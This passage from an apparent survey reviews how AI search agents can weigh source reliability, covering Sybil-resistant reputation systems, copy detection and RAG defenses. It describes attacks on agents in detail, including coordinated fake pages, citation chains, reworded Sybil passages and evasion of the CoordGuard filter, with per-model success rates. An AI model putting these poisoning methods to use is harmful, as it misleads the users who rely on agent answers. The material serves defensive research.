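Verified identity shows who made a claim but not whether the claim is true, which is its most basic limitation. The maker of program B can pass every check described here and still exaggerate what the program does. The Journalism Trust Initiative says it does not fact-check individual stories.

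Defenders reply that verified identity ties people to their past conduct. Adler and colleagues point out that a service can suspend a user who breaks its rules, and that the user can't return under a new name because they have only one credential. This directly addresses whitewashing, and it would also help honest newcomers. If nobody can start again, a system can give new members some weight from the first day, which EigenTrust could not do.

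An identity system that gives sources less privacy makes it harder for them to escape a bad record. Under the rules that Adler and colleagues propose, a forum that bans someone for fake reviews can't warn other forums, because nobody can link that person's pseudonyms. A publisher's legal name would let a bad record follow it from one domain to the next, at least until the owner set up another company. In either case, somebody first has to discover that a claim was false and record who made it.

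## Weighting sources by their past accuracy

An agent that records which claims turned out false may not need to know who its sources are. It can start every source at zero weight and adjust that weight according to how the source's recommendations turn out. An anonymous employee who warns people about program B could then earn as much weight as a university, and a rich publisher would also have to earn its weight through accurate recommendations.

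This approach also forces attackers to publish recommendations that turn out well before they can do harm, because a new fake source has no record and therefore no weight. If the system correctly sets how much weight a source gains from good recommendations, the fakes have to do roughly as much good as the harm they can do later.

The approach can also work when fakes greatly outnumber honest sources. *DSybil* (Yu, Shi et al., 2009) notes that only about 0.1% to 1% of honest users vote on any one item in a recommendation system, which is 1,000 to 10,000 votes on a site with a million users. Under SybilLimit, an attacker with 1,000 attack edges could get enough fakes accepted to match or outnumber those votes.

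### Why simple scoring fails

Suppose an agent gives each new source a little trust and takes it away after a bad recommendation. A source can defeat this rule by whitewashing, which means returning under a new name to get fresh trust. However small the starting trust is, the total damage has no limit over time.

A trial period doesn't solve this. If the agent ignores a source until it has recommended ten good products, a fake review site can list the market leader in ten categories and then recommend program B. The ten good recommendations didn't help the agent, because it was ignoring the site at the time.

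Even without a trial period, a source can collect credit for correct votes that don't affect the agent's choice, such as recommending a program that a hundred trusted sites already recommend. A designer could give more credit to whoever recommended the program first, but attackers can often guess what will be popular and publish early. For example, an attacker can use a language model to write a favorable review of a new phone within minutes of its announcement.

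Yu and colleagues show that several other natural rules also fail against a clever attacker. If each success adds a fixed amount of trust instead of multiplying it, the number of bad picks grows in proportion to the number of fakes. The same happens if the system rewards every correct vote, because a million fakes can all recommend the same good items until each is fully trusted, and then each can cause one bad pick. If the system chooses items at random, with better odds for those that have more trust behind them, the damage can still grow with the square root of the number of fakes.

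### How DSybil builds trust

DSybil is a method for repeated choices in which each item is either good or bad and the user only needs to find some of the good ones. In each round, the software picks one item from a set, and the user then reports whether it was good. With the settings that Yu and colleagues recommend, the rules are as follows:

1. Every source starts with a trust of zero.
2. The software adds up the trust of the sources that recommend each item. If any item has a total of 1 or more, trusted sources have settled the matter, and the software picks such an item. Otherwise it picks an item at random.
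3. If a random pick turns out well, the sources that recommended it and have no trust yet share 0.5 equally. The software then doubles the trust of every source that recommended the item.
4. If a settled pick turns out well, nobody's trust changes.
5. If any pick turns out badly, the software halves the trust of every source that recommended it.

Rule 4 stops fake sources from gaining trust by recommending items that many others have already recommended. However, fakes can deny honest sources credit for recommending a good item by pushing it over the threshold. The user still gets a good item whenever they do this.

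Under rule 3, a fake can still gain trust without influencing the choice, because the software picks the item at random and then credits any source that was right to recommend it. The protection is a limit on how often this can happen. When a reliable source recommended the random pick, its trust doubles too, and before long its vote alone can decide choices.

A thousand times as many fakes delay an honest source by only ten doublings of its trust. If 1,000 new sources recommend a good random pick, each ends the round with a trust of 0.001. If a million fakes join them, each source ends with about 0.000001, and its trust must double 20 more times to reach 1. With a billion fakes, it must double 30 times.

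### The limit on bad picks

Yu and colleagues proved that, whatever the attacker does, the expected total number of bad picks is at most

(1 + 2*p*)/(*pf*) × *D* × ⌈log₂ 4(*W* + *M*)⌉

*p* is the minimum share of good items in each round. Guides are honest sources with the user's standards, and *D* is the smallest number of guides that together recommend a share *f* of the good items. *W* is the largest number of honest sources that recommend any one item, and *M* is the largest number of fakes that do so. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The total number of fakes over time does not appear in the formula, so fakes that return under new names do not raise the limit. The software doesn't need any of these values, or a list of the guides, as input.

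If *p* and *f* are both 0.5, *D* is 5, *W* is 1,000 and *M* is a million, the logarithm rounds up to 22. Each guide can therefore gain trust at most 22 times before it settles choices alone, and five guides can gain trust at most 110 times. Half the items are good and guides recommend half of those, so a guide gains trust on a quarter of random picks, and the software makes at most about 440 random picks. About 220 of these are bad. The other 220 are good but may also give trust to fakes. By the proof, each of them adds at most three bad settled picks, or 660 altogether, so the software makes at most about 880 bad picks.

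| Most fakes behind one item | Times each guide can gain trust | Limit on bad picks | Random picks that would produce as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 520 | 1,040 |
| 1 million | 22 | 880 | 1,760 |
| 1 billion | 32 | 1,280 | 2,560 |

The last column is a problem for anyone who makes few picks. Random picks would be wrong half the time, so with a million fakes, the guarantee is no better than picking at random until the agent has made 1,760 picks. DSybil may do much better than its guarantee, but no method can avoid all early losses. Yu and colleagues proved that when half the items are good and there are five guides, an attacker with a million fakes can make any method accept about 48 bad picks.

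Guides can make occasional mistakes. Each time the software picks a bad item that a guide recommended, the guide needs one more doubling to recover, and in this example the limit rises by at most nine.

### A year of votes on Digg

Yu and colleagues illustrated the formula with a year of data from Digg, a site where people voted for news stories. The data covered 36,103 stories and nearly 45 million votes. They imagined a reader who picked 20 stories a day from 100 good and 100 bad ones, and who shared the taste of only one user in a hundred. A good story had 1,239 honest votes on average, about 12 of them from people with the reader's taste.

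Even with 10 billion fake voters per story, at most about 12% of the reader's picks would be bad in theory. This limit falls to about 6% if the reader had used DSybil for a day before the attack began, and to 4% if they had used it for a month, because the guides would already have earned trust. Without an attack, 1.3% would be bad. In simulations, fakes that voted for every bad story had no effect because they never earned any trust. Fakes that voted for good stories for five days and bad ones on the sixth did more damage, but less than the theoretical limit.

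The result depends on a few very active voters. Even among the 1% who shared the reader's taste, five people or fewer could cover 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, covering that share would have taken about 240 people, and the limit on bad picks would have been around 48 times as high. The number of items each honest voter covers therefore matters more than the number of honest voters. Doubling the items each guide covers cuts *D* and the limit by about half, while doubling the number of honest voters lowers the limit by only about 5% in the example with a million fakes.

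The web has some sources like this, such as magazines that test hundreds of programs. But a search agent sees a source only if the search engine returns it. Reading only ten results keeps *M* at ten or fewer, a much tighter cap than the weekly computing puzzles that Yu and colleagues suggest for limiting fake voters. However, those ten results must include the guides. If an attacker's pages push the guides out, *f* falls toward zero and the limit on bad picks grows without bound.

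### The Influence Limiter

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the Influence Limiter, which limits how much a source can mislead based on how much it has improved past predictions. The system predicts how much a user will like an item and updates the prediction as each source's rating arrives. When the user later rates the item, the system checks whether each earlier rating moved the prediction closer to the user's rating or further from it.

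A rater gains credit for making predictions more accurate and loses it for making them less accurate. On the next item, the system limits how far the rater can move the prediction, so that the worst possible damage is no more than the rater's credit plus a small allowance of *c*/*n*. An attacker with *n* fake raters can therefore do at most *c* of net damage in total.

Suppose the system predicts whether a program is good on a scale from 0 to 1 and measures error as the squared difference from the truth. To limit the total damage from 1,000 fake raters to 1, it gives each new rater an allowance of 0.001. If the prediction is 0.5, a new rater can move it only to about 0.501. If the program proves good, the error falls by about 0.001, and the rater can move the next prediction about twice as far. An honest rater needs about a dozen such successes to gain full influence, and about ten more if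 the system has to withstand a million fakes.

The system wastes much of what honest raters know while they build up credit. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*), and that any equally robust method must lose about that much in the worst case, because a rater who guesses at random can look well informed for a while. No useful system of this kind can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fakes. DSybil is consistent with this result because it caps the number of fakes behind each item.

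A rater who repeats what the prediction already reflects earns no credit, which solves the problem of empty votes. But Yu and colleagues object that fakes can rate first. A fake that rates an obviously good program a minute before the honest reviewers do earns credit for information the system was about to get anyway. It can then use that credit to give a false rating more influence, leaving the user worse off than if the fake had never existed, even though the system records no net damage.

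The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. It doesn't limit the damage a false rating may do by making the system misinterpret later honest ones. Resnick and Sami note that this threat is serious because recommender systems often use well-known formulas, so an attacker can work out in advance how a rating will affect later predictions.

### Sources an agent meets only once

DSybil and the Influence Limiter both need repeated feedback on the same source, but a search agent may never visit most websites more than once. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) addresses this by pooling the experience of a whole community, so that honest users can learn from one another through long chains of indirect contact.

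In this model, each round proposes an interaction between two participants, such as a user and a merchant or a web page, and a central program sets the probability that the interaction goes ahead. The program keeps a table of these probabilities, one for every pair, which all start at 1. After each round, a learning algorithm uses the results to make small cuts, which lower the probabilities, and small joins, which raise them. If a pair's probability is *P*, the new value is (1 − *C* − *J*)*P* + *J*, where *C* is the cut and *J* is the join. For example, a pair at 0.8 with a cut of 0.15 and a join of 0.05 moves to 0.69.

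Christiano compared the result with an ideal in which the honest users know one another, and know the good websites, from the start and deal with nobody else. With *N* participants and *T* interactions, the honest group's total payoff falls short of this ideal by at most the order of

*ρ* × ∛(*NT*²)

where *ρ* is the most that anyone can gain or lose in one interaction. The guarantee holds for every possible honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. The proof relies on the fact that cutting off outsiders would itself be a series of small changes. If a group were doing much worse than it would alone, the algorithm would have found those changes profitable and made them.

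The average shortfall per honest user depends on the share of participants who are honest, but not on the size of the community. If that share is *α* and each participant has *k* interactions on average, the shortfall is on the order of *ρk*^(2/3)/*α*. If a tenth of participants are honest and each has 1,000 interactions, the shortfall is 1,000*ρ*, ignoring constants. This equals the maximum stakes, so the guarantee is worthless. With a million interactions each, the shortfall is about a tenth of the maximum stakes. For an example in which users do one another favors, Christiano estimated that each user might need tens of thousands of interactions, though better mathematics could reduce this to hundreds.

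The protocol is also weaker against Sybil attacks than DSybil is. For a fixed number of interactions, multiplying the number of participants by a thousand raises the permitted loss tenfold, while increasing the number of fakes from a million to a billion raises DSybil's limit by less than half. Christiano acknowledged that the guarantee was too weak to discourage attackers from creating fakes, and suggested requiring a deposit from each new user.

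The protocol also assumes that interactions happen one at a time and that everyone learns from each result before the next begins. Popular AI agents may answer thousands of people at once, so a new fake source could mislead many of those people before anyone reported it.

### One bad installation

These guarantees limit the total loss over many choices, so they suit choices where each mistake does little harm, such as which news story to read. A dull story wastes a few minutes, and the reader's opinion of it helps improve the next choice. But if an agent installs a malicious program on an office computer, the damage may be done before the agent can learn from the mistake.

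An attacker can also earn trust on small decisions and exploit it on a large one. A fake site could give good advice on 50 free fonts and then recommend a fraudulent $5,000 purchase. DSybil counts the purchase as one bad pick, the same as a bad font. An Influence Limiter that measured damage in dollars would do better, because the site would have to save users almost $5,000 before it could cause that loss. But the limiter would also leave most honest sites with little influence on large purchases.

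*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) notes that most learning methods with guarantees of this kind assume the learner can recover from every mistake. The paper studies the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, which is found by multiplying together the chances for each round. An agent that is 99.9% safe on each of 1,000 choices has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

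Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the mentor's behavior, the agent can ask less and less often and still be nearly as safe as the mentor. The basic rule in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is to act alone in situations similar to those the agent has already asked about and to ask for help in unfamiliar ones.

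The same work points out that an agent observes only whether a catastrophe occurred, not how likely it was. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about rare disasters. If each program a site recommends has a 5% chance of being malicious, there is a 36% chance that the first 20 are all harmless. Limiting what an agent may do in a single action can reduce the damage even if the agent can't estimate the source's reliability any better.

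### Finding out what was true

All three methods also depend on learning how a choice turned out, which can take years for a backup program. Sharing results would shorten the wait. If each of 1,000 users has to restore a file about once every two years, the group tests the program more than once a day on average. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a service, called Cairn. Agents check a data source or tool with Cairn before using it and afterwards submit a rating with evidence. Cairn gives older ratings less weight and treats scores based on little evidence with caution. The researchers tested it in simulations with raters that lied, colluded or behaved well to avoid suspicion. But an attacker can create raters as easily as websites, so agents also need to decide how much weight to give each rater.

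Other designs use signals that are available immediately. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) updates each source's reliability after every question, using scores the system computes for the retrieved documents. A blockchain can protect those scores from tampering but can't correct a score that was wrong from the start. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses reliability scores set by hand and suggests that later versions could learn from signals such as the time users spend on a page. Time on a page measures interest more than truth, since a well-written fake could hold a reader's attention as long as an honest review.

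An agent that has a record may also fail to use it well. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reports that memories of past experience changed which other agents a language model consulted, but it detected no improvement in the model's answers. The agents differed mainly in what evidence they could access, so the result is only weak evidence about how memory would help against liars.

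### Estimating accuracy by cross-checking

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes RA-RAG, a system that estimates sources' past accuracy without waiting for feedback. It compares different sources' answers to the same questions. An agent could use it to score a review site before following any of the site's advice.

RA-RAG starts by giving every source a weight of 1. For each test question, a language model answers separately from each source's documents, or answers "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant. The system groups answers that mean the same thing and treats the group with the greatest total weight as correct. For each source, it then calculates *w*, the share of the source's answers that match the ones treated as correct, and sets the source's new weight to *Nw* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources.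 With nine sources, one that matches 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches 10% of the time gets −0.1. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stop changing.

RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable, takes the first four that have relevant information, and answers the user's question by a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the text the model had to process by 99%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

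Hwang and colleagues tested the method with nine artificial sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time. They used 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to measure accuracy. When seven of the nine sources were right only 10% of the time, RA-RAG answered 55.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 32.7% for a vote with equal weights. It did as well as a system that was given each source's true reliability.

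Hwang and colleagues also tested RA-RAG on real claims, using Google News to check statements by two politicians and posts by a breaking-news account on X. RA-RAG estimated that 17.5% of the first politician's statements were true, while fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of them true. For the second politician, the estimate was 53.9% and the fact-checkers' figure was 60.6%. RA-RAG classified about 94% of the politicians' statements correctly but only 80% of the X posts, because fewer sources had covered such recent events. Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialized topics, where there is little to check claims against.

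RA-RAG succeeded with seven bad sources out of nine, even though a majority of liars would normally win a vote, because the bad sources split their votes among different wrong answers. For each question, the researchers prepared nine wrong answers, and each source that was to give false information picked one at random. If all nine sources answer, the correct answer gets about 2.5 votes on average, 1.8 from the two good sources and 0.7 from the seven bad ones. The bad sources' other 6.3 votes are spread over the nine wrong answers, about 0.7 for each, so the correct answer usually wins even before RA-RAG adjusts any weights.

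A company that runs seven fake review sites would have them all recommend program B. If the seven bad sources in the experiment had likewise given the same wrong answer every time, that answer would have received about 6.3 votes, against 2.5 for the right one. RA-RAG would then have treated the wrong answer as correct and given the bad sources a weight of about 7 and the two good sources a negative weight. When it repeated the vote, the good sources would have counted against their own answers.

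An attacker with fewer fakes could copy accurate information on almost everything and lie about one product. A site that answered 199 of 200 test questions correctly would score higher than nearly any honest source. Since RA-RAG stops after the four highest-scoring sources with relevant information, four such sites could supply the entire answer about program B, with the honest sites left out.

The system also estimates reliability in advance and updates it only occasionally, so a hacked site would keep its good score until the next update. More frequent updates would shorten that period, but each would still compare sources only with one another. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also tested its method for handling unreliable documents on artificially generated contradictions. These tests don't show whether an agent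 can recognize agreement that an attacker has arranged.

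## Can an agent tell coordinated fakes from independent agreement?

Counting agreement works well when sources are independent. Suppose five sources each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and one source's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. With 11 such sources, that rises to about 92%. An agent can therefore get a good answer from mediocre sources without knowing which of them are best.

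The gain disappears if one party controls three of the five sources. Its three pages always agree, so they form the majority regardless of the other two. The majority is then right 70% of the time if the party is honest, which is no better than a single source, and always wrong if the party lies.

Sources can also be partly dependent, for example when several reviewers start from the same press release. If the errors of *m* sources all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the sources together are worth

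*m*/(1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1))

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five sources are worth about 1.7, and no number of sources is worth more than two. Bara showed that this formula, which had served as an approximation, is exact in a simple model where the sources are equally accurate and their errors follow a normal distribution. Bara also had a language model read the same documents repeatedly and found a correlation of about 0.72 between its reading errors. By the formula, any number of such readings is worth less than 1.4 independent ones.

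An agent's builder may therefore gain little by having several copies of a model read the same search results and vote. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumor more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

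### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Database researchers studied this problem before language models existed, because websites often copy facts from one another without saying so. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), look for copying in shared mistakes. Two independent sources will often both give the right answer, but they will seldom make the same mistake, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones.

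Their method compares all the facts that two sources both state. It multiplies the odds of copying, as they stood before the comparison, by

(1 + *cε*/(1 − *ε*))ᵗ × (1 − *c* + *cn*/*ε*)ᶠ × (1 − *c*)ᵈ

Here *t* is the number of facts on which the sources give the same true value, *f* the number on which they give the same false value, and *d* the number on which they differ. An independent source has an error rate of *ε*, each fact has *n* possible false values, and a copier copies a share *c* of its facts.

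Suppose that independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, each fact has ten possible false values, and copiers copy 80% of what they publish. Each shared true value then multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared false value multiplies them by about 40, and each difference divides them by 5. If the agent starts by assuming a 20% chance of copying, ten facts can lead to very different conclusions:

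| What two sources state about the same ten facts | Probability of copying |
|---|---|
| Ten shared true values | 61% |
| Eight shared true values and two shared false ones | 99.9% |
| Eight shared true values and two differences | 4% |

Using the formula requires knowing which values are true, but finding the true values requires knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating each. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy a third, with a few errors of their own. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. In the first round, the software estimates an 87% chance of copying between two independent sources that share three values, and a 99% chance for each pair among the copiers and their original. After the software first estimates the true values, the 87% drops to 18% because the three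 shared values appear to be true. The copiers and their original share false values, so their probabilities remain high.

The software then reduces each vote according to the chance that the source copied it. If three sources give the same answer and each pair has a 40% chance of copying, the first vote counts 1, the second 0.68 and the third 0.46. With these reduced votes, the software gets four of the five researchers right. It gets all five right when it also gives more weight to sources that have been accurate.

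Later work extended the idea. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) notes that a source that copies only some of its facts may be much more or much less accurate on the facts it shares with another source than on the rest. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports checking thousands of sources in seconds on a single server. However, these methods work on structured data, where entries that describe the same fact are already matched.

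A search agent usually compares two pages on a single claim, such as that program B is the best choice. With the numbers above, the chance of copying between two pages that share the claim is 91% if the claim is false and 23% if it is true. The agent doesn't yet know whether the claim is true, so the method can't help until the agent has compared the two sites on other subjects.

An attacker can also prepare for that comparison. Suppose two fake sites share 20 true facts and one lie, and the attacker makes them differ on five unimportant details. The formula then gives only an 11% chance of copying. Honest sites can also look like copiers, for example when many of them list the same outdated price. Dong and colleagues adjust for false values that are more common than others. But *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared mistakes stops working when sources copy from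 a good source, because there are few mistakes to share.

### Answering from each page separately

Another approach is to assume that some pages may be fake and try to limit how much a few of them can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, in which the language model answers from each passage separately, so a fake passage can't affect how the model reads the others.

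For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG takes the most common answer. For other questions, software extracts keywords from each passage's answer and keeps those that appear in enough of the answers. The model then answers the question from these keywords alone. In the short-answer tests, when all ten passages produced an answer, a keyword had to appear in at least two of those answers. Two fakes could therefore get the name of program B through this filter, though a single fake could not.

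RobustRAG can sometimes guarantee that an answer will survive any attack of a given size. Suppose that one of ten passages is fake and the nine genuine ones favor program A by 6 votes to 3. The fake can add only one vote for another program, so A wins whatever the fake contains. With a split of 5 to 4, the guarantee fails because the fake could produce a tie.

With one fake passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues' defense, RobustRAG, could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. Even without such a guarantee, the attacks they tried on RobustRAG succeeded at most 15% of the time, while undefended models failed in over 90% of cases in some tests. The guarantees shrink as the number of fakes grows and disappear at five in ten, because they require honest passages with useful information to outnumber the fakes.

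Answering from each page separately works less well when the answer depends on two pages, such as one that gives a program's price and another that gives its storage limit. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by using the separate answers only to choose passages. A second model compares each pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The software then finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the language model reads that set together. If several sets are equally large, the software picks the one with higher-ranked search results.

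Shen and colleagues' main guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the passages are fake, the model that detects contradictions makes few enough errors, and the number of passages is large. If the same limits held with eight honest passages and two fakes, the detector would have to find false contradictions in no more than about 6% of honest pairs and miss no more than about a third of the contradictions between honest and fake answers. The second limit would be stricter if the detector also made many errors on honest pairs. The detector they used classified about 91% of ordinary test pairs correctly and 70% of deliberately difficult ones, so it might not meet these conditions. With a perfect detector, the method would work whenever fewer than half the passages were fake.

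In tests where GPT-4o-mini answered questions about recent news using ten passages, an attack in the top-ranked passage cut accuracy from 77% to 49% without a defense and from 76% to 70% with ReliabilityRAG. That attack used hidden instructions, but Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with false statements.

Shen and colleagues treat a high search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, but Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Fake sites and phone numbers have already reached AI answers, which supports Xiang and colleagues' more cautious view.

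Neither method works well once fakes dominate the results. Li, Guo and Xu (2027), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, let three fake passages compete with honest ones for the five places in a model's context. The fakes used different wording but supported the same wrong answer. At least one fake got in for 94% of the questions, and all three did for 53%. With RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG, the attack succeeded 23% of the time when one fake got in, 52% with two and 59% with three. (The two methods gave identical results because, with short answers, both chose the most common one.)

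Two fakes among five passages can form the largest agreeing group if the honest passages are irrelevant or disagree. This is a bigger problem for recommendations, because honest reviewers often disagree. Suppose ten search results include three fakes that recommend program B, while two honest reviewers recommend A, two recommend C, and the other three each recommend a different program. B gets the most votes even though seven of the ten results are honest. Three fakes out of ten also exceed the one-fifth limit in Shen and colleagues' main guarantee.

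### How search agents respond to agreeing fakes

Search agents without such defenses vary greatly in how easily they are misled by fake sources that agree with each other. In June 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of 13 models on 308 cases each. The cases covered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and each question had six versions of the attack and one clean version. The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

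These overall rates understate the problem because they include three attacks, out of six, that relied on hidden text or misleading snippets and hardly ever worked. The other three manipulated the apparent quality or number of sources. The forged-authority attack used one page that imitated an institution. The second used three pages of different kinds that agreed without mentioning one another. The third, a citation chain, used a fake authority, a review that cited it, and a forum post that cited both.

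| Model | Forged authority | Three agreeing sources | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23% | 34% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% |
| Average of all 13 models | 14% | 25% | 37% |

The citation chain was the most effective attack on average, although it was the easiest to recognize as a single source. The review and the forum post openly relied on the fake authority, so they were not independent evidence, but most models apparently gave them weight anyway. Even when the chain failed to get its product recommended, it noticeably moved the answer toward the attacker's position in 15% of cases.

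These attacks succeeded more often when more distinct sources agreed, but not when one source was copied more times. With Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two distinct sources and 77% with three. Moving the fakes up or down the list of results made no clear difference. Copies displaced as many honest results as distinct sources did, so the loss of honest results doesn't explain the rise.

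Apparent independence is a less certain explanation, because the distinct pages also came from different kinds of sources and may have offered different arguments. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) reports that, in a simulated social feed, hostile posts from several sources changed agents' positions no more reliably than the same number of posts from one source. This suggests that source count alone may not always matter, although a feed of opinions is quite different from a product search.

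The two most resistant models seem to have succeeded in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often said that the planted pages might be coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini ran only 1.4 searches per case on average, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied mostly on what it already knew. This works for established products but gives little protection on subjects that are newer than the model's training data. (The two models also behaved very differently when the task was to install software.)

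Attacks succeeded somewhat less often when a defensive prompt told the agent to examine its sources, compare them with one another and watch for planted instructions. The success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Comparing sources is usually good advice, but it can fail against coordinated fakes because the fake pages agree with one another.

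Tests of newer models have covered somewhat different attacks. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They edited one page in a fixed set of search results to promote a real business, such as a hotel, and revised it up to 20 times in response to the model's rankings. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials across the two models. Claude Fable 5 did well in the invented-company test described earlier. Neither test measured how a newer model responds as the number of agreeing fakes increases, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score may not carry over to its successors.

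Checking whether each page is true would not be enough either, because a true page can mislead an agent by answering a slightly different question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added such pages to the search results of three agents on four sets of questions. For example, a user might ask which film officially won an Oscar, and the page might name the film the presenters first announced by mistake. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 in the worst case.

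Agreement made these true pages more harmful too. When ten added records all gave the same neighboring answer, one agent answered 49.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% when the records gave several different answers. In another test, telling an agent to state exactly what each piece of evidence supported reduced the share of neighboring answers from 20.7% to 14.3%.

### Fakes in different words

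An agent could try to catch coordinated fakes by looking for pages with similar text. The simplest measure divides the number of distinct words that two passages share by the number that appear in either. Identical passages score 1, and passages that share no words score 0.

In July 2026, Lee and Kim tested this measure in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*. For each question, they had a language model write six passages that supported the same wrong answer. In one version the passages were nearly identical, and in the other the model reworded them until they shared few words. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 caught every set of near-copies and none of the reworded sets.

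Rewording also made the lie more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave the model Qwen2.5-72B ten passages for each of 500 questions: the six fakes, two passages that supported the correct answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time with near-copies and 22.8% of the time with reworded fakes. Even with near-copies, the model answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It mostly declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer.

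A better filter compares meaning instead of words. Software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. This caught most of the reworded fakes, but it also flagged honest passages on the same topic:

| Similarity threshold | Reworded sets caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
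| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle row is less acceptable when the filter checks a full page of results. Ten results make 45 pairs. If the filter flags 1.8% of honest pairs and its errors are independent, it has about a 56% chance of flagging at least one pair among ten honest results. The errors are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but the filter would still raise many false alarms.

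### Removing the group that agrees

CoordGuard, which Li and colleagues introduced in October 2026, also uses embeddings, but it looks for groups of passages instead of similar pairs. It scores each pair by multiplying the passages' similarity to each other by the lower of their two similarities to the question. It then links pairs whose scores are unusually high for that set of search results. Passages connected by these links form a group, and the software scores each group by how similar, relevant and numerous its members are.

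In its strict mode, CoordGuard removes the highest-scoring group, if there is one, and the language model answers from what remains. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions with several random samples, using the same attack that had defeated RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. Among questions where at least one fake reached the model, attack success fell from 57.6% to 16.7%.

The strict mode lowered accuracy on questions without fakes from 32.8% to 19.2%. The same model got 15.5% right with no search results, so searching had raised its accuracy by 17.3 percentage points, and the strict mode left only 3.7 points of that gain. CoordGuard removed passages for 90% of the ordinary questions, almost as often as for the attacked ones (92%), and on average it removed about half of the five passages.

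A milder mode removes a group only if it scores higher than most groups found in ordinary search results. With a different embedding model, this mode had an attack success rate of 33.1% and an accuracy of 31.5% on ordinary questions. An agent that faces few attacks would do better with this mode, because it keeps most of the benefit of searching.

| Defense | Attack success on exposed questions | Accuracy without an attack |
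|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| CoordGuard, strict | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| CoordGuard, milder | 33.1% | 31.5% |

When Li and colleagues deleted a group of passages that CoordGuard had found, attacks succeeded 13–18% of the time, compared with nearly half the time when they deleted the same number at random. The reduction therefore doesn't come merely from deleting text. The accuracy lost when there is no attack varies with the questions, and was only 1.6 points on a set whose questions require facts from several passages.

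CoordGuard is weakest against a single fake, because it has no other fakes to be grouped with. When Li and colleagues held the questions and honest passages fixed, one fake succeeded against CoordGuard 21% of the time, while two succeeded 7% of the time and three 8%. Voting methods are weaker against several fakes than against one, so a system might use both. It would still need a way to decide which to trust when they disagreed.

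Attackers who tried to avoid CoordGuard had limited success. Attack success rose from 18% to 22% when they selected passages that scored lower, and to 29% when they wrote less closely coordinated fakes. Giving each fake a different argument for the same lie made no clear difference, because each fake still had to discuss the subject of the question. However, none of these attackers optimized their text against the complete system, and the models that answered the questions were small by current standards, with at most nine billion parameters.

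### Why honest agreement looks the same

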